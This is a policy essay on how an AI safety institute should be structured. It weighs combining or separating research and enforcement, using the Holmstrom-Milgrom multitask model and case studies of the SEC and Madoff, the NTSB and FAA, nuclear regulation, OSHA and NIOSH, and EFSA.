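*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what happens when someone has several tasks and an employer can measure some of them better than others. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests do not measure.

A simple version of the model fits an agency that does both enforcement and research. Let t₁ be its effort on enforcement and t₂ its effort on research. For each unit of effort it gets a reward of b₁ for enforcement and b₂ for research. The reward might be a larger budget, praise from a minister, or one fewer unpleasant hearing. The effort has a cost, which is

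(t₁² + t₂²)/2 + k·t₁·t₂.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The number k describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same few experts.

The agency chooses the efforts that give it the largest reward after subtracting the cost. At that point, the reward for a little more of each task just equals what the extra effort costs:

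b₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and b₂ = t₂ + k·t₁.

Solving these two equations gives

t₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²) and t₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²).

The reward for enforcement appears with a minus sign in the formula for research. So when k is positive, a legislature that rewards enforcement more will get less research, even if it values research as much as before. Suppose that k = 0.5 and the reward for research stays at 0.5:

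| Reward for enforcement | Effort on enforcement | Effort on research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the reward for enforcement rises from 0.5 to 0.9, research falls by four-fifths from 0.33. The agency's total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.93, so a minister would see people working harder and might be pleased. To restore research to its earlier level, the minister would have to raise the reward for it from 0.5 to 0.7. That is difficult if nobody can tell good research from bad until years later.

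These numbers assume that an agency is like one person dividing up a working day, but a real agency can hire separate people for each task. The model also assumes fixed rewards and leaves out a larger budget, which could pay for more research and more enforcement. The reward for research can include the staff's enjoyment of it, which may be large in a laboratory full of scientists. Nobody has measured k for an AI safety institute. If k were zero, research would stay at 0.5 however much the legislature rewarded enforcement.

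Research and enforcement can also help each other, which makes k negative. The Bureau of Chemistry's mould test for ketchup, for example, served both. With k = −0.5, raising the reward for enforcement from 0.5 to 0.9 increases research from 1.0 to 1.27.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the work well. A strong reward for the measured part would draw effort away from the rest. In the model, it is also better to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. This implies that an agency should not tie budgets or promotions to the number of cases, and should assign research and enforcement to different people.

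### When an agency's goals conflict

Biber applied this reasoning to the US government and concluded that agencies neglect a goal when it is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen without laziness or capture. Even if an agency's leaders want exactly what Congress wants, Congress cannot be sure of that, so it judges them by the results it can see.

His main case is the US Forest Service, which must produce timber, provide for recreation and protect wildlife. Some observers have accused it of putting timber first. Logs leaving a forest are easy to count, but rare animals are often hard to find, so it is difficult to show that a species is doing better.

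An agency could solve the problem by finding better ways to measure what it neglects. Biber doubts that many will, because some things can't be measured with current methods and others depend on disputed values. Agencies also have habits, and the committed staff they need tend to be committed to the main goal. An AI institute would have similar trouble with research into whether a model hides its abilities from testers, because a test that finds nothing could mean either that the model is honest or that the test is poor.

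Biber then compares several remedies. Congress can take decisions back, but it delegated them because it lacked the time to make them. It can split the agency, but this is often not feasible when the goals are closely connected. It can also have a second agency watch the first, with the power either only to comment on decisions or to block them, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Biber thinks the power to block is better at ensuring that the neglected goal gets some minimum of attention, but brings more delay and lawsuits.

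In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan questioned how much blame such conflicts deserve. Commentators had blamed regulators with competing missions for the American housing crash, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The agency that oversaw drilling in the Gulf, for instance, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them. According to a Cato Institute review, Carrigan combined statistical comparisons of agencies with case studies of several, including the Gulf regulator, the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear safety agency.

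His statistics partly support the commentators. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan compared a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. They seemed to struggle largely because their programmes forced them to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An institute would be in that position if it helped a company fix a model's weaknesses and later fined the company for them.

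The comparison cannot show that extra programmes caused all of the difference. Legislators may give more programmes to agencies whose work was already difficult, and an agency with one simple goal can more easily show that it has succeeded.

Carrigan also warns against assuming that splitting missions will fix an agency's problems. Ranking an agency's goals can lead staff to neglect the lower ones, and he found that separating missions, even within one agency, can cause coordination failures. His mathematical model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows why combining missions may still be better. Staff with two missions may do harm because they don't know which comes first. But the tasks may also need coordination, and that need is greatest in the same situations where the confusion does the most damage. An agency with two missions can therefore perform badly and still do better than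 two separate agencies would.

### How the SEC missed Bernard Madoff

The SEC's handling of the financier Bernard Madoff is an example of such failures. The agency writes rules for American securities markets, examines the firms in them, and takes offenders to court. In December 2008 Madoff confessed to a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, in which the organizer pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC had been receiving warnings about him for 16 years.

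The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why. His staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He told senators that the SEC had received six substantial complaints and knew of two sceptical press articles (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). One complaint arrived in three versions between 2000 and 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

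The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations. The surest way to expose a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent party whether the trades took place, and SEC staff came close to doing so several times:

| Inquiry | What staff did | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Sought trading records held by a central depository | They got the records from Madoff instead of the depository |
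| 2004 examination, Washington | Drafted a request for data to the NASD, the brokers' own regulator | They never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 examination, New York | Asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades | It reported no activity, and the manager did not follow up or tell the examiners |
| 2006 investigation | Asked the NASD whether Madoff held options on a certain date | The NASD said he held none, and staff took no further steps |

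The Washington and New York teams did not know about each other until Madoff told one of them.

Lack of expertise explains much of this. The Washington team chose to look for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order to profit from the price change. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that the team's managers said they chose this because it was the group's area of expertise. The complaint they were following up had raised several other problems, including doubts about whether Madoff was trading at all. The team's choice fits Wilson's account, since people often turn an unfamiliar problem into one they know how to solve.

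The SEC did employ people with the right skills. Its specialists in investment advisers would have known to check Madoff's returns and confirm that his clients' assets existed, but nobody consulted them. The examination office kept them apart from the staff who examined brokers, and Madoff was both a broker and an adviser. Carrigan warned about this kind of coordination failure, and here it happened inside a single office.

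Supervision was also poor. Neither the 2004 nor the 2005 team had a branch chief, the manager who normally directs examiners' daily work. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators junior staff were "too trusting" of Madoff and got too little support from their supervisors when they had doubts.

It is less clear that rewards mattered much. Kotz found no evidence that money, family connections or pressure from senior officials had influenced the inquiries, and his testimony contains little about what SEC staff gained by bringing one kind of case rather than another. Some staff decisions do fit the two-task model. The team that never sent its letter was saving time, and the 2006 investigators spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an adviser, which was much easier to settle than whether he was a fraud. But inexperienced staff who did not believe the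 complaint might have made the same choices under any system of rewards.

The SEC's legal powers did not make up for these weaknesses. Private firms considering investing with Madoff could not force him to disclose anything, yet many saw the same warning signs and did not invest. The SEC's inquiries helped him, because he told hesitant investors that the agency had examined his business and found no fraud. An AI company could use a government test in the same way, so a weak test by an official regulator may be worse than no test.

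In *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure* (Khuzami and Walsh, 2009), the officials running the SEC's enforcement and examinations accepted that the agency had lacked expertise. They promised five specialized enforcement units, more training, and experts with market experience. About a third of examiners were already in a programme to qualify as fraud examiners. The SEC had some 790 examination staff for about 11,300 investment advisers, 8,000 mutual funds and 5,000 brokers, so spending a month on one difficult firm left less time for many others.

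Khuzami and Walsh also cited figures to show how hard their staff were working. Since late January 2009 the SEC had filed 458 enforcement actions, compared with 359 in the same period of 2008, and had opened 1,377 investigations, compared with 1,290. They admitted that numbers "do not tell the whole story". But the SEC had failed with Madoff because it conducted its inquiries badly, not because it conducted too few.

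### The SEC's economists

In September 2009 the SEC merged its small Office of Economic Analysis with its risk assessment staff to form a division for economic and risk analysis, its first new division since 1972. The division was meant to bring economists and people who understood complex financial products into an agency run mostly by lawyers. It has been called the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis since 2013.

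Having economists did not guarantee that the SEC's rule writers would listen to them, but a court soon gave the rule writers a reason to. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required companies' voting materials to include board candidates nominated by shareholders who had held at least 3% of the company's voting power for three years. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued.

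In July 2011 a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*. The law requires the SEC to consider how a rule will affect efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. The judges held that the agency had not done so adequately because it failed to estimate some costs, relied on thin evidence for the benefits, and did not answer serious objections. In March 2012 guidance, the SEC's lawyers and economists told rule writers to involve economists from the earliest stages.

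The ruling in effect gave the agency more reason to do economic analysis well. A rule with a weak analysis could now fail in court, however good its legal drafting, so the lawyers needed the economists. The ruling resembles one of Biber's remedies, in which outsiders can sue to make an agency attend to a goal it has neglected. It also had the drawback Biber would expect, because companies could use the same argument to delay rules they disliked.

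The court rewarded some kinds of economic work more than others. Finding a new way to detect fraud, for example, does nothing to protect a rule from a lawsuit. The division also supports enforcement and examinations, but after 2011 its managers had good reason to give rules priority. A law that required an AI institute to justify each decision scientifically would probably protect its scientists' jobs and influence, but many of them could end up spending their time writing long documents for judges.

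### Do people who leave for industry go easy on it?

An agency that builds expertise then has to keep its experts, and companies can usually pay them more. Many SEC lawyers later join private firms that defend clients against the SEC. Critics of this "revolving door" worry that SEC lawyers will be gentle with firms that might hire them.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, set that worry against the opposite possibility. Lawyers who want a well-paid job may try to win favour with future employers by relaxing enforcement. Or they may enforce the law more aggressively, to build up skills and show them off. A firm that defends clients against the SEC has little use for a lawyer who is bad at SEC cases.

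An earlier version of the study favoured the second explanation. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported that it covered 336 SEC lawyers in civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive than their colleagues. They were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or name a chief executive as a defendant.

The study covered only cases that reached court, so its data would not include a case that a lawyer quietly dropped beforehand. Michael Smallberg, of a watchdog group that had studied former SEC employees, told The New York Times that his group had found them in contact with current staff long before cases reached court. The comparison also does not show that ambition caused the aggression, since law firms may simply hire the SEC's most energetic people. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*,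 called the research on enforcement staff inconclusive, which seems right.

An AI tester would often join the company whose models he or she had tested, while an SEC lawyer usually joins a law firm with many clients. But AI companies also want technical skill, and finding a serious flaw in a well-known model would be a good way to show it. The incentive to find such flaws would weaken if the institute's best people spent their days preparing legal files, because that work would teach them fewer of the skills an AI company wants.

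### The SEC's expertise now

The SEC has recently lost many of its experts for reasons that have little to do with mission creep. In 2025 the Trump administration pushed federal agencies to cut staff and end remote work. That fiscal year, 871 people left the SEC, about 18% of its workforce, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026). The losses varied across the agency:

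| Part of the SEC | Staff at end of fiscal 2024 | Share who left in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment Management | 219 | 24% |
| Chief Accountant | 43 | 23% |
| Trading and Markets | 276 | 22% |
| Enforcement | 1,305 | 18% |
| Examinations | 1,079 | 14% |
| Economic and Risk Analysis | 191 | 12% |

Of these groups, the economists' division lost the smallest share of its staff, and it still had 170 people in December 2025, according to the SEC. The divisions that write rules for funds and exchanges lost much larger shares. GAO interviewed 61 SEC employees in mission-critical jobs, and 33 said departing colleagues had taken unique or specialist knowledge with them. GAO cautions that the interviewees may not represent the whole staff, and most of the interviews took place in May and June 2025, too early to show the full effect of the departures.

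The SEC's budget request for fiscal 2027 covers 4,177 full-time staff, up 3.8%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*. The agency will find it easier to hire new staff than to replace the knowledge of those who left.

SEC enforcement actions have fallen too, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm adds that the SEC's leaders do not treat the number of cases as a measure of success, and that payments to harmed investors nearly tripled in 2026, to about $731 million. The leaders' view is reasonable, because an agency can easily increase its total by bringing small cases. But agencies are more likely to make this argument when the total is falling. In 2009, when the total was rising, SEC officials cited it to the Senate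 as evidence of hard work.

The SEC has also tried to make its measures of individual staff less precise. By 2020 it had replaced a five-level employee rating with a two-level one, in which nearly everyone could be an "accomplished performer". Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers some support for this change, since weak rewards draw people away less from work that is hard to measure. GAO estimated in 2022 that 56% of employees disagreed that the system made meaningful distinctions in performance.

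### What would an AI institute count?

AISI has over 100 technical staff, so any new legal duty would occupy a noticeable share of them. A minister or a committee of MPs would want to know whether the institute was carrying out that duty, and would ask for figures that are easy to collect.

| Work | What outsiders could count | Likely change if the institute also enforced the law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before a decision | Models tested, days taken, deadlines missed | Grows |
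| Investigating companies | Cases opened, orders issued, fines | Grows |
| Handling incident reports | Reports answered | Grows |
| Maintaining free testing software | Users and updates | Shrinks slowly, because users would complain |
| Inventing new tests | Papers and tools, which reveal little about quality | Shrinks unless a current case needs them |
| Studying whether models hide their abilities | Very little for years | Shrinks early |

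A made-up example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose an institute has 300 people, of whom 150 are technical, and each works 45 weeks a year. The law requires it to assess 40 models a year, and each assessment takes eight testers six weeks, or 48 weeks of work. Ten of the companies contest the result, and answering each one takes another 60 weeks of work. The total is

40 × 48 + 10 × 60 = 2,520 weeks,

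which is the work of 56 people. That leaves 94 for research.

Now suppose the companies release twice as many models and contest twice as many results. The legal work needs 112 people, which leaves only 38 for research, about 60% fewer than before. The institute's duties and budget have not changed, but it does less research because of the companies' release schedules.

Hiring more people would help, but good testers are scarce. Automation could help more, since AI can run many routine tests, but it may not free much time for research. The SEC has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to bring more frequent document requests with shorter deadlines. If an institute used the time it saved in the same way, it would test more models with its existing methods.

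Some research would gain from enforcement, as some did at the Bureau of Chemistry. The two jobs probably help each other less the further ahead the institute looks. A new method for catching a deceptive model would help every later investigation, but testers with a decision due within days cannot wait two years for it. Research that helps with the next case would therefore be fairly safe, while research on risks that no current model poses would be the easiest to postpone. An institute that stopped doing this longer-term research could look competent for a year or two, until new models made its tests obsolete.

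The institute's culture could change as well. AISI's researchers accepted lower pay to do research, and some would leave if their work became mostly casework. Their replacements would include lawyers and investigators, who would rightly expect a regulator to enforce the law. Companies might also become more guarded with all the staff. After a few years, the researchers could be a minority managed by people from enforcement.

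A legislature could give research its own staff and budget, and ask outside scientists to judge the results. This would apply the model's conclusion that hard-to-measure work should be a separate job. Research would also need protection during emergencies, when managers borrow researchers for urgent cases. Kotz's office found the same problem at the SEC in 2009, and considered recommending a rule that examiners pulled away for a more urgent project should return afterwards and finish the examination they had left.

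## Does it help to keep investigators apart from regulators?

Researchers with a protected budget still work for the head of the regulator. A legislature can go further by putting research or investigation in a different organization from rule-making and enforcement. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the aviation safety rules and runs air traffic control.

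### Why Congress made the NTSB independent

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. The board could criticize the FAA in public, but it relied on the department for money and administrative support.

In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots landed safely, and within a month the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a safer locking mechanism. The FAA's administrator instead accepted a promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to get the doors changed, and issued no binding order. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

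The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. Congress explained in the law that investigators had to be free to criticize other agencies, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other", as quoted in the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

Independence would probably not have saved the Turkish plane. The board had already found the fault and published its recommendations while it was still part of the Department of Transportation. But it had no power to make the FAA follow them, and the 1974 Act did not give it that power. The Act did require the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

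### One investigation, from crash to reply

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

An airline has to notify the NTSB of such an accident immediately, and the board sends a team. The board has few people for this work. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. That is more than six cases per employee, even counting staff who don't investigate.

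The board copes by borrowing experts from the organizations involved, which it calls parties. The FAA is a party by law. The board chooses the others, accepting only those with useful expertise and excluding lawyers and insurers. In this case the parties included the Army, the airline, and the unions for pilots and air traffic controllers. Their experts help collect the facts, and each party can submit its own view of the cause, but the board's staff write the analysis.

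The board can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas, but it still had trouble getting information. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide what investigators requested, sometimes after agreeing to. She also said that some FAA staff feared retaliation, and that some would talk only because they had retired or soon would. At a public hearing in the summer of 2025, the board separated FAA managers from their subordinates because it was concerned that sitting together was influencing their answers. An internal FAA inquiry would have had even more trouble getting these people to speak freely, which is a good argument for an outside investigator.

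When the board finds an urgent danger, it makes recommendations before its final report. By March 2025 it had calculated that a helicopter at the maximum altitude on Route 4, which followed the river past the airport, could pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on runway 33. On 11 March it asked the FAA to close that stretch whenever planes were using the runway. The FAA had already restricted helicopters there in January, according to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*. Three days after the request, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts. The board recorded that this went further than it had asked.

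On 27 January 2026, the board's members voted on the probable cause, their formal statement of why the accident happened. In NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, that statement begins with the FAA, which placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, did not regularly review routes and data, and did not act on earlier recommendations. The members also blamed overloaded controllers, the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet, and the Army for not making its pilots aware of how far wrong their altimeters could be. They made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

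On 14 September 2026, the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board gives this rating when an agency disagrees with a recommendation, offers an alternative it considers inadequate, or takes too long.

### Why the findings stay out of court

Companies can help the NTSB investigate an accident without helping to write evidence for plaintiffs, because the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board accident report in a civil action for damages. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. When the plaintiffs planned to use the board's report at trial, United and the engine maker, General Electric, invoked this ban in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District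 of Illinois.

Because of the ban, the board does not decide who pays. If its statement of probable cause could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the parties would fight over its wording, and their engineers would volunteer much less information. The protection is limited, though, because lawyers can generally use the investigators' factual records and hire experts to argue for the same cause that the board found. Bereaved families therefore have to prove, at their own expense, what the board has already concluded.

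Companies still have reasons to try to influence the findings. After several major crashes had strained the board's resources, its chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organization RAND to examine how it worked. A company could be both a party to an investigation and a defendant in lawsuits about the same crash, and its engineers would see the wreckage before the families' lawyers could. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) recommended strengthening the party system and giving a fuller account of causes, close to the long list in the Washington case.

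The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes a stronger proposal from some experts, who want the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities. That would work less well for AI, because few outsiders know as much about a company's newest model as the people who trained it, whereas a good laboratory can test a broken cargo door without the manufacturer's help.

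### How often does anyone follow the board's advice?

By 2000 the NTSB was reporting that recipients had adopted more than 80% of its recommendations since 1967, and it has since quoted similar figures. This is a high share for non-binding advice.

The figure covers recommendations that the board has closed, and the board itself decides whether each one ended acceptably. It counts an alternative to what it recommended as a success if it considers the alternative good enough. Every change counts equally, whether it took a week or ten years, and whether it involved a new training course or new equipment in thousands of aircraft.

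The board and the FAA disagree mainly about equipment. Most aircraft near busy airports must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The board also wants them to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The board has campaigned for such warnings since at least 2008, according to Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the board that it would not pursue further requirements at that time.

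The board later simulated the collision with such a system on board and found that the jet's crew would have heard a warning 59 seconds before impact, with the helicopter's direction and distance. The alert they actually got came 19 seconds before impact and said only "Traffic, traffic".

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters in July 2026 that he could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. But the bill that the Senate passed unanimously in December 2025 had fallen one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, which passed its own bill in April 2026. On 17 November 2026, leaders of the transport committees in both chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In (Walsh 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, which matters because the Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position.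 About 18 years after the board began its campaign, there was still no rule.

The FAA did act on much of the rest. Bedford told senators in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that the agency had reduced arrivals at the airport. In March 2026 the FAA also stopped letting controllers at busy airports across the country rely on helicopter and airplane pilots to see and avoid each other. Controllers now have to use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart. The Air Current reported that the FAA's parent department had agreed to a review of the safety culture in air traffic control, and that the department's inspector general planned an audit.

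Two-thirds of the FAA's replies were not labeled "unacceptable", but that share is not comparable with the board's 80%, which covers cases the board has closed. The two-thirds reflects how the board viewed the agency's plans and progress after seven months.

### What the FAA already knew

Warnings of a collision near the airport had been accumulating for years. Homendy's testimony includes these figures:

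| Source | What it showed near the airport |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports with information on close calls between helicopters and planes, February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Cockpit collision alarms | About 15 a month telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft, April 2023 to March 2025 |
| Radar records for two helicopter routes | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 |
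| The FAA's automated risk system | Planes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, October 2021 to December 2024 |

The last figure adds up to more than 15,000 encounters, which Flying magazine called near misses. That term is too strong, because many probably involved ordinary flights whose pilots could see each other. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to dismiss as routine.

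The automated system also produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. The reviewers had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if its staff focused more on whether a company had followed its safety plan than on whether the plan was working.

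Controllers in the airport's tower saw the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 or closing the part beside the airport. Senior managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. It refused because its charting rules used that label only for traffic on the ground. The FAA took the part of the route beside the airport off its charts six weeks after the fatal collision, about 12 years after the near collision.

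Bedford accepted the main criticism and told senators that the problem had been "a failure to translate that data into action". Separation had done little to prevent that failure. Most of the information was in FAA systems, and few outsiders could see the most useful parts. The law allows the NTSB to study a hazard before an accident, but with 2,500 new cases a year, it spends most of its time on accidents that have already happened. The FAA's own separate office for overseeing air traffic control safety, created in 2004, did not get the route moved either.

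In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned of continued risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight, according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026).

### Splitting the atomic agency

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating commercial nuclear power. The commission's regulators needed to know whether emergency cooling would work if a reactor lost its water, but the division that ran safety research also developed new reactors and gave them priority. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling standards.

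The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Reactor development went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress separated regulation from promotion, but it put a research office inside the new regulator so that the regulator's staff would not depend on the promoters for evidence.

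The regulator had its own research, but that did not guarantee it would use the findings. In 1975 the new commission published a large study, started by the old one, which found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators worried about most. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted.

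After that accident the regulator created another office to analyse incidents at nuclear plants independently of the staff who licensed the plants. An office of this kind might have noticed the encounters over Washington. The nuclear regulator dissolved the office in 1999 and distributed its work among other offices. The research office, which Congress had written into law, survived.

### A research agency that can enter the workplace

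The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created two agencies in different departments. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, writes and enforces workplace safety rules. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in what is now the Department of Health and Human Services, does research and recommends rules to OSHA.

NIOSH can enter a workplace, inspect it and question people there as part of its research, but it cannot fine anyone. Employers and workers can also ask it to evaluate a hazard. NIOSH is a closer model for an AI safety institute than the NTSB because it can study a danger before anyone has been hurt.

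The weakness of this arrangement is that OSHA can take decades to act. In 1974 NIOSH recommended a limit of 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre of air for silica, a dust that scars the lungs. OSHA adopted that limit in 2016.

Separation was only part of the reason for the 42-year delay. Courts require OSHA to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that industry can feasibly comply, and employers fought the silica rule. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. A single agency would have faced the same courts and employers. But GAO also recommended that OSHA and NIOSH cooperate more consistently on research, which suggests that separation hindered their work. It is hard to say how much of the delay it caused.

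### The case against separation

Around 1980, industry groups and some members of Congress wanted a central scientific body to assess chemical risks for all federal regulators. They suspected that agencies were bending the science to support rules the agencies had already chosen. Congress had the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, study the idea. The council's 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, is usually called the Red Book.

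The Red Book distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates a danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. An assessment has four steps:

1. Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a particular harm.
2. Dose-response assessment asks how the chance of harm changes with the amount.
3. Exposure assessment asks how much of it people actually encounter.
4. Risk characterization combines these answers into an estimate of the harm to expect.

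The council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct, but advised against putting them in separate organizations. Its main reason was that assessors have to make judgments that science cannot settle. For example, they may have to estimate how a small dose affects people from how a large dose affects rats. Wiley faced the same problem with benzoate when he drew a smooth curve through doses he had not tested. Scientists in a separate organization would still have to make such judgments, and their own values would influence them.

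The council also feared that a separate body would answer the wrong questions, or answer the right ones too late, because it would not know what the regulator had to decide. Regulators would still need scientists to interpret the results, so the government could end up paying for two teams. The council looked at how agencies, including OSHA and NIOSH, had organized this work and found no good evidence that separate bodies did better.

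It recommended other protections, including that an agency publish a written assessment before making a decision and that outside scientists review it. It also recommended that agencies agree in advance on guidelines for the judgments that science leaves open. Such guidelines would make it harder for a gatekeeper to hide extra caution in a risk estimate, because outsiders could see where the estimate departed from the usual method. They would protect a scientist less if the scientist's boss wanted a different answer.

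### Why Europe chose the opposite

Europe's food regulators had lost the public's trust. Scientists identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and food safety, and ministers assured the public for years that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for a fatal brain disease in ten people. The European Commission also drew heavy criticism for its handling of the crisis.

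A 2002 European law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, but left the Commission and member governments to decide what to allow. The Commission did not want to hand these decisions to scientists, because they involve political choices that someone has to answer for. The EU later combined the two roles for AI when it set up the AI Office.

EFSA's opinions have made it easier to see who decided what, though they have not ended arguments. In 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern about glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The member governments could not reach a large enough majority for or against renewing its approval, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. Anyone who disliked the result could examine EFSA's opinion, the governments' votes and the Commission's decision separately.

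Critics still attacked the science. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate a probable cause of cancer in 2015. EFSA's scientists had been separated from politicians but were not independent of industry, since they relied partly on studies that manufacturers had paid for. A 2019 law therefore required companies to tell EFSA about studies when they commission them, and EFSA to publish the studies they submit.

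The Red Book and EFSA's founders both held that the public should be able to read the assessment separately from the decision. Their advice differed partly because they were solving different problems. A second organization may make things worse if regulators are slow or use inconsistent methods, but better guidelines within the same agency are unlikely to persuade people who no longer believe anything it says about safety.

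### When would separation help an AI institute?

Investigators who are separate from the regulator are free to blame it, as the NTSB did in the Washington case, and can do research without the pressure of enforcement deadlines. But someone else decides whether to act on their findings.

A rough calculation shows how high that price can be. Let f be the share of serious dangers that the testers find, and a the share of their findings that someone acts on. The share of dangers that gets fixed is f × a. Suppose that a combined agency would act on 95% of its own findings, and that a separate regulator would act on 80% of an institute's. The separate institute is better only if it finds at least

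0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

times as many dangers as the combined agency would. If the regulator acted on only half of the findings, the institute would have to find 1.9 times as many. These shares are invented, but they show that separation depends on two things: how much more the testers learn when they cannot punish anyone, and how seriously the regulator takes them.

A legislature can do something about both. It can give the institute a legal right of access, as NIOSH has, and establish it by a statute that a minister cannot undo in a reorganization. It can also require the regulator to answer each finding in public by a fixed date and to employ enough technical staff to understand the findings. The NTSB's experience suggests that a duty to reply makes disagreements visible but does not always settle them.

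Timing is harder to fix. The NTSB took a year to settle on the cause of the Washington collision, and it judged the FAA's replies more than seven months after that. Even the 90 days the law allows for a reply would be too long for an institute that tests a model a few weeks before release. The regulator would have to answer within days, or have the power to delay the release until it did.

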